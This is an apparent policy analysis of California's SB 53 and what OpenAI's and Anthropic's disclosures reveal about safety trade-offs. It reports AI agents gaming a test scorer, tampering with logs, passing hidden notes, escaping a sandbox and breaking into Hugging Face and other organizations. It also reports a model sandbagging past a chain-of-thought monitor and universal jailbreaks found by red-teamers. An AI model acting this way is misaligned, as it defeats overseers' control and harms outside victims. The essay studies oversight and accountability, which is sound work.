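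The UK AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours of manual attacks on the safeguards to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a system's protections across many different requests. The jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited hacking requests when the institute allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI observed that skilled groups found such jailbreaks faster than less skilled ones. Hours of testing are therefore a much better measure of the resources a company used than of what it learned.

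OpenAI's testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks of their own and 14 partial ones. The company wrote that these were "not blocking and will be remediated". This is the closest either card comes to recording a decision to release first and fix problems later. If waiting had no downside, OpenAI would presumably have fixed the known jailbreaks before the release. Its defense is that the monitor was one of several safeguards, since the company also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and could restrict or ban users. A company that waited until it had fixed every jailbreak might also never release anything. So OpenAI probably made a trade-off, but it is unclear how much risk it accepted or how long a delay it avoided.

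OpenAI also skipped six of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, because of "infrastructure challenges". GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the 34 tasks that OpenAI ran, so its score on all 40 would have been between about 77% and 92%. OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as "High", and a lower score on the missing tasks would have been a reason for fewer safeguards. Skipping them may have saved engineers some time, but it probably did not make the release less safe.

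### The February allegation: missing safeguards

The Midas Project objected to a different part of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model rated "high" without safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, such as the monitor, but the Midas Project alleged that it lacked separate safeguards against misalignment, which should catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026). Since SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

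The argument assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding framework in February, before it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May. But most of the public dispute was about what the Preparedness Framework required.

OpenAI had addressed this in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model with "High" cyber capability required these safeguards. It explained that it had meant they were necessary only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

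Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

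The card gives this last objection some support. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and has had to "lean on proxy evaluations". When discussing simulated attacks on computer networks, it describes results that suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multistage attacks. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results.

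OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy. It treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the capability. Had it applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule. The protections triggered by the cybersecurity rating were ready at launch, while OpenAI was still building those that the same caution about autonomy would have required.

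According to the card, OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm as adequate safeguards for internal use would, and said it was "accelerating work" on better safeguards.

Suppose a court found that OpenAI had broken its framework. This could have happened in at least three ways:

- **A resource trade-off.** OpenAI knew that the rule applied, and released the model without the safeguards because finishing them would have meant a delay or a heavy cost in computing power.
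- **A drafting error.** OpenAI had always planned to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and wrote the rule badly.
- **A different reading.** OpenAI sincerely thought that the text already meant this, and the court disagreed.

OpenAI would probably have written much the same note under any of the three explanations, so the note does little to show which is right. Its admission that its monitoring was inadequate fits the first explanation best, because a company has more reason to prefer a narrow reading of a rule when it is not ready to meet a broad one. But a company that believed it did not need the safeguards yet would probably also have left them unfinished.

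Internal records could resolve much of this uncertainty. If the Safety Advisory Group had used the narrow reading months earlier, the most likely explanation would be a drafting error, but if staff noticed the problem shortly before launch and then discussed how long the safeguards would take, the most likely explanation would be a trade-off. The card cannot replace those records because OpenAI published only a summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

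In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard. By September, OpenAI accepted that its framework required safeguards for Astra's use inside the company, citing both the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". This matches the reading OpenAI gave in February. OpenAI had to monitor all of the model's tool use, have people ready to stop it, and pause work that did not comply, which gives some idea of the resources the safeguards require. A company hoping to release a coding model in February would have had reason to avoid this work, but that does not show that it influenced OpenAI's decision.

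### The September allegation: missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint concerned three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had described risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI had not assigned a tier to any of the three models. The Midas Project considered the omission especially serious for loss of control, which had recently become a public concern because of OpenAI's own agents.

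OpenAI said that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework.

The missing tiers matter more in some categories than in others. The table compares the tiers in the binding framework with the ratings in the Astra card.

| Risk | Tiers in OpenAI's binding framework | Nearest rating for Astra | Tier a reader could infer |
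|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | "Critical" | Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | "High" for biological and chemical risks; below "Critical" for biological ones | Probably Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None set out | No tier to match | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Below "High" for AI self-improvement; no overall rating | Tier 1 or Tier 2 |

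For cyber offense, the omission makes little difference. OpenAI defines Tier 3 in its binding framework in almost the same words as "Critical" in the card, so anyone who compares the documents can work out the tier. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI could not have assigned a tier because it had not defined any. Forlini overstates the framework's commitment by describing it as a promise of a tier from one to three in all four categories. The Astra card also has long sections on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical risks, although Forlini's article reports that the system cards have no sections corresponding to the four categories.

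OpenAI did not publish Astra's tier for loss of control, the risk for which readers most need one. In OpenAI's framework, a Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra meets part of this description. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra followed instructions to attack a forbidden target, a monitor that could also see its actions caught it every time. Astra also fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the framework treats as part of loss of control. Readers cannot infer the tier from these results, because a reasonable person could choose either one.

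OpenAI does not plainly promise in its framework to publish a tier for each model. It writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it an obvious defense. The Midas Project's case is stronger if several passages are read together. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents the results of its risk assessments in its transparency reports. SB 53 requires those reports to be public and to summarize the results. OpenAI therefore either assessed loss of control under its framework and owed the public a summary, or did not assess it and probably broke the framework.

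OpenAI could answer that the Astra card's sections on alignment and monitorability are that summary. These sections are detailed and in places unflattering. In them, OpenAI concedes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It seems uncertain whether such findings count as the result of a catastrophic-risk assessment without a conclusion about the overall level of risk.

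A proven breach here would be weaker evidence of a resource trade-off than one in the February case. Once a company has run the tests, writing "Tier 3" beside a result takes almost no extra work. OpenAI also left the tiers out of three releases in a row, which suggests a standing practice more than a rush to meet one launch date. The staff who wrote the system cards may have kept using the Preparedness Framework's ratings without adding the tiers, or OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded that the old ratings were enough.

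Loss of control is the most likely exception, because assigning a tier there would have required judgment and possibly more testing. Contrary to Forlini's description, the framework does not attach a fixed set of safeguards to each tier, so a Tier 2 rating would not automatically have delayed Astra. But OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why its safeguards were sufficient for a model at that tier. The missing tier would be evidence of a trade-off if internal records showed that OpenAI avoided the rating because the explanation might delay the launch, or that it lacked the staff to make the assessment. Without such records, an oversight or a lawyer's narrow reading explains the omission at least as well.

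## Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Companies do not have to publish a transparency report while only their own staff use a model. They have a strong reason to use it early, because a better model can help build the next one. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

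Safety testing before internal use therefore slows research. Suppose a new model would raise a company's research speed from 1.5 to 2 times its old pace. If the company keeps the model from its researchers for four weeks of tests, they do the work that would have taken three weeks with the model, so the tests delay research by about a week. Outsiders would not see that delay or a decision to skip the tests.

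*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), discusses an Anthropic model known only as Model 2. Anthropic describes it as "somewhat more capable" than its Claude Mythos 5 and plans to use it only internally. If Model 2 is above SB 53's computing threshold, the internal-use summary may be the only SB 53 document that ever covers it specifically, unless it causes a serious incident.

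### Whether "any assessment" means there must be one

One sentence of the act, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house. The developer must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

The act does not define "reasonable", set a maximum interval or expressly allow Cal OES to reject a schedule. A company could argue that once a year is reasonable, since it only has to review its framework that often. A regulator could reply that legislators deliberately chose three months as the default. Even three months is a long time at the pace METR estimated, since Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months. If a company files on March 31 and June 30, and its staff start using a new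 model on April 2, Cal OES might not hear of the model for almost three months.

"Any assessment" could mean whatever assessments exist, in which case a company that made none would have nothing to summarize. The law firm O'Melveny reads the duty more strictly, writing that developers "must report their assessment" of the risk on a recurring basis, which implies that each developer has one.

The framework's tenth topic supports the stricter reading, because a large developer could hardly describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use without doing any assessments. The fourth topic also implies that assessments exist when a company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. Because a company has to follow its framework, a promise to assess every model before extensive internal use would be binding, and the company would then have to summarize each assessment. But a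 company that promised to assess internal use "where appropriate" would have far more freedom. SB 53 therefore probably requires some assessment of internal use, but leaves the timing and depth to the company.

Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks Anthropic has kept a lot of this freedom. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of his criticisms is that the company's compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, Anthropic could shorten its tests of an internal model without breaking the framework, and Cal OES would receive a summary of a less thorough assessment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin and defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A safety team needs flexibility to change its tests when it learns something new, but a research team in a hurry could also use it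 to shorten them.

The act does not specify who must carry out the assessment. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The act's phrase "any assessment" might cover an outside study like this. Each company would then have to send Cal OES a summary of the parts about its own catastrophic risks. A company could argue that the duty covers only assessments it makes itself.

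### Who can read the summaries

Companies submit the summaries through a secure portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES. The portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the sentence that creates the duty but gives no template, minimum length or list of questions. The act lists four things the incident reporting mechanism must include but has no such list for internal-use summaries. Unless the form inside the portal requires more, each company decides what to include in its summary.

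Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company has filed on time, because it is not required to disclose its filing schedule to anyone but Cal OES.

Government also has fewer duties for handling the summaries than for handling incident reports. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, and it may share them with other parts of government. The act's provisions on reviewing and sharing reports do not mention internal-use summaries, so they do not require officials to read them, though an official may well read every one closely. Cal OES's annual report will cover only incidents, so the summaries need not appear there even in anonymized form.

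Cal OES does not say on its page how many people handle the summaries or what training they have. A cybersecurity office would probably find it easier to judge a claim about stolen model weights than a claim that a model is not hiding its abilities. It would need AI alignment specialists or outside help to question the second claim properly.

Because the summaries are confidential, a company can tell Cal OES about an unreleased model without telling its competitors, so it has less reason to be vague. But SB 53 requires only a summary, so a company can often leave out an awkward detail by treating it as too minor to include.

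### Anthropic's public risk reports

The closest public counterpart to these summaries is a series of risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The series grew out of a trial in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for obligations the policy might later create. Anthropic issued further reports in February and August 2026.

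The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of July 15. It covers misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has a section on how Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, and an appendix on monitoring. Some monitoring happens after a model has acted, while other safeguards block actions or confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

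Mowshowitz had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He found that Anthropic had revealed "rather alarming" information it did not have to disclose, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. His view of the company improved somewhat, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The case would be evidence of a trade-off if staff knew a safeguard was missing and chose not to add it to save time or computing power, but it could also have been an oversight.

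The results a company selects for its summary can change how large a model's advance appears. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of model capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The researcher test is more relevant to internal use, so a summary that included only the index result would make Model 2 look like a minor step, even though everything in it was true.

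### METR's October 2026 review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part of the August report about misaligned models. The three METR researchers relied only on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

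Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

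If METR is right, a "low" risk rating in a summary is very weak evidence about resources. Suppose that, with models this limited, a company would reach a "low" rating 95% of the time if it had funded its monitoring properly and 90% of the time if it had cut that funding. These percentages are invented, but with any similar pair, a "low" rating would barely change the odds that the company had made a cut. The rating should become more informative as models grow more capable, because it will depend more on the safeguards. This assumes the company's methods can distinguish adequate safeguards from inadequate ones, which METR doubted.

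After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because examples of what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. Still, people who saw only the public version were likely to think better of the safeguards than people who also saw the examples. METR's finding does not establish why the monitoring was weak. The company might have given it too few engineers or too little computing power, or the problem might simply be hard.

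METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites this as a reason not to treat METR as independent. But such ties would be more likely to make METR too lenient than too harsh, so they are a stronger reason to doubt its agreement that the risk was low than to doubt its complaints about the evidence.

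### What a shorter version can leave out

The public and private versions of the August report also differ on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

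The difference matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a model needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official might file the summary away after reading that Anthropic was below 2, but would have a reason to call the company after reading that it might be above 2.

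A summary can also contain mistakes that its readers cannot catch. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarizing a survey about the use of its models. METR also criticized the survey for its small sample. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

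*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization. If Anthropic had sent Cal OES summaries at the end of March and the end of June, it would have unknowingly left the January break-in out of both.

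A company can give outside reviewers fuller records and still withhold them from the public. METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for its study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sending the same evidence to Cal OES in confidence would largely avoid that risk, but SB 53 does not require it.

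Anthropic has responded more broadly to doubts about its evidence by promising evaluators more access. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges). Jurkovic and colleagues did not have that access because Anthropic had engaged them under earlier terms, and they expect different terms in future. The commitment is voluntary and does not change what Anthropic must send to Cal OES.

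## Critical safety incident reports

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. These reports could be good evidence of safety resource trade-offs, because a failure can expose a safeguard that a company postponed or never paid for. However, SB 53 defines these incidents so narrowly that, according to Cal OES, OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

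### Four types of incident

The table paraphrases the act's definitions, which AGORA reproduces.

| Type of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
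| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to someone's death or injury.

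Legislators narrowed the list of critical safety incidents when they amended the bill in early September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the amendments reduced "certain categories" to incidents that "actually result in harm". It did not name the categories, but the most likely are stolen weights and loss of control, which now count only if they cause death or injury. The amendments also took models below the computing threshold out of the bill, and the act only encourages developers to report incidents involving those models.

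The harm requirement excludes most near misses, which can reveal as much about a neglected safeguard as an accident does. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They point out that if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will learn little it would not have known anyway.

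### What a report contains

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The act, in the text published by Counsel Stack, lists four items for the report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
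- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

None of these items covers the cause of the incident, the number of staff responsible for preventing it, whether a monitor was running, or whether the team was working to a deadline. A company could volunteer such details in its statement, but a few sentences without them could also meet the requirement. If the company later learns that cutting a safeguard caused the incident, it may amend its report but does not have to.

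Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES can choose whether to review their reports.

Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized annual report, which will cover only the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. So few companies train frontier models that even a short description of an incident might identify the developer. Cal OES will therefore probably have to keep the report general, with little about causes unless companies volunteer them.

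### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but the agents could still use Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages.

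On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They give this sequence of events:

- **May:** During training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent doing both late in the month.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
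- **July 4–7:** Heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory. OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- **July 8–13:** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13.
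- **July 16–21:** Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 automated actions by the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who studied the agents' behavior, wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

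### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The attack does not fit any of the three types that require harm. Arnold and Llerena say it caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The lack of injury rules out the types for stolen weights and loss of control, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The attack resembled a catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but the damage fell far short of the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.

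That leaves the fourth type, deception of the developer, which has several conditions.

The model must be a frontier model. OpenAI describes the internal model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Arnold and Llerena treat both as frontier models, but outsiders cannot confirm from this description that either was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

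The model must also have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in August, when Greenblatt reported that agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting their cheating and had tried to tamper with logs. Tricking a scorer may not count, because a scorer grades the agents and does not restrain them. Tampering with logs is closer to the definition, because a developer relies on logs to see what its agents have done.

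The deception counts only if it happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exception, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words "this behavior" better. The exception would not cover the events of May, because those happened during training.

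The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because a theft of test answers is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A regulator could reply that the condition concerns risk and does not require harm. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". But the act gives no baseline for "increased", so OpenAI could answer that the attack only revealed an existing risk.

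The case for a mandatory report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but this last condition keeps it uncertain. OpenAI itself had to make the first judgment about whether the incident qualified. A company that decides an incident does not qualify files no report, and SB 53's reporting rules do not require it to explain that decision.

The start date of the 15-day period could also matter. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due on August 4. If the law had required a report of what responders found on June 27, that report would have been due on July 12, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A short statement to Cal OES might not have stopped them, but someone at OpenAI would have had to decide how to describe agents that were passing notes and moving through the network.

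### What Cal OES and OpenAI have said

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report about the attack. State legislators asked about it at an August 10 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, who leads Cal OES's homeland security division, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but did not specify which threshold he meant. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, without answering yes or no.

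Snow also acknowledged that the state knew of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure. His office had since briefed developers on their reporting duties. He testified more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings, so the evidence of log tampering was not yet public. Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

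OpenAI has been less definite. John Lindsay, who works on security for the company, told legislators that he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until OpenAI finished its investigation, and offered to follow up. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED did not say whether these included Cal OES.

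Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's promised public account would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. She was likely right, since the August reports contain far more than the four items the law requires. But OpenAI chose when to publish them and what to include.

### Signs of a trade-off before the attack

OpenAI's voluntary account gives some evidence about resources, mostly about monitoring. The company already had automated monitors that read its models' chain of thought. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate what the July monitors could have done, because OpenAI improved them after studying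 the attack.

The purpose of the test explains why OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. It is a weaker explanation for the missing monitors, because a monitor could have alerted staff to an agent on the open internet without interfering with legitimate attempts at the task. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving the monitors off. Doing so presumably saved some computing power, because OpenAI has since committed "significantly more compute resources" to this kind of monitoring, but staff may have left them off simply because they trusted the sandbox.

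The decision on June 27 is also ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported it as one of the missed signals, and OpenAI would have lost time by stopping the test. But OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board on July 5, eight days after its responders had identified it. That suggests poor communication at least as much as a reluctance to lose time.

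After the attack, OpenAI traded research progress for safety: it paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) had already written that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". These effects suggest that stronger safeguards would also have been expensive and slowed research before the attack, but they do not establish that anyone at OpenAI had considered those safeguards and rejected them.

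The outside researchers did not settle this question. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and covered the period from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked. They could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why the company had left the agents unmonitored.

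### Other losses of control

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many failures. In his November lawsuit, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The incidents he mentions include attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information and one on OpenAI's own systems.

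The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or give dates for the 80. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That statement does not necessarily contradict the later figure, because the company was still investigating and a model can escape control without entering anyone's account.

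SB 53 required OpenAI to report one of these incidents only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or met the deception test. The first annual report from Cal OES could therefore accurately list no critical safety incidents, even though OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times that year.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. It found the first three when it searched its own test logs in response to OpenAI's announcement. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told legislators that a partner running the tests had left the internet connected by mistake, although Claude had been told it had no access. Claude then used basic techniques to break into three real organizations whose names closely resembled those of the invented targets. Guru said the break-ins affected no customer data. The fourth incident was the January break-in that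 Anthropic's search had missed.

SB 53 does not seem to have required Anthropic to report these incidents either. Mission Local writes that the law did not cover them. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which would rule out the deception type of incident. Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty would not have applied to it.

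Guru described the cause as a miscommunication with a contractor, which is not in itself a trade-off. The time Anthropic took to notice is more informative about trade-offs. It disclosed the first three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests it could have searched its logs earlier without a huge effort. Guru said the company was now setting up monitoring for tests that touch the internet. Anthropic had apparently run such tests without adequate monitoring, though she did not say whether this was to save money or because nobody had thought it necessary.

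### What incident counts can show

It is tempting to treat a high number of incidents as proof that a company spent too little on containment. But the number of incidents a company knows about depends on three things:

known incidents = test runs × share of runs in which an agent escapes × share of escapes that the company detects

Better containment lowers the second factor, and better monitoring raises the third. In a hypothetical example, two companies each run 100,000 tests. The first spends little on safety. Its agents escape 50 times, and it detects 10% of the escapes, or five. The second spends heavily on safety. Its agents escape only 10 times, but it detects 90% of the escapes, or nine. Comparing only known incidents would make the second company look almost twice as bad, even though its agents escaped one-fifth as often.

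The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow a good comparison of the two companies. Anthropic found three break-ins among about 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000, before it learned of a fourth. Bonta's figure of more than 80 for OpenAI doesn't come with the number of test runs, and it may include events milder than break-ins. After the attack, OpenAI also reviewed millions of records of its models' past runs, so it may have found some of the 80 only because it looked harder.

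How a company learned of an incident, and how long that took, is usually better evidence about its monitoring. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack about nine days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own and contacted the FBI. OpenAI says it made the connection because of a July 19 alert from its own security tool. But the attorney general writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. If he is right, OpenAI's monitoring performed worse than the company has acknowledged.

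Repeated failures also reveal much more about a company's priorities than a single escape through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's agents misused the same internal service in May, June and July, and staff had noticed each time before the attack. A company that keeps running tests after such warnings has at least had an opportunity to weigh the delay from pausing them against the danger.

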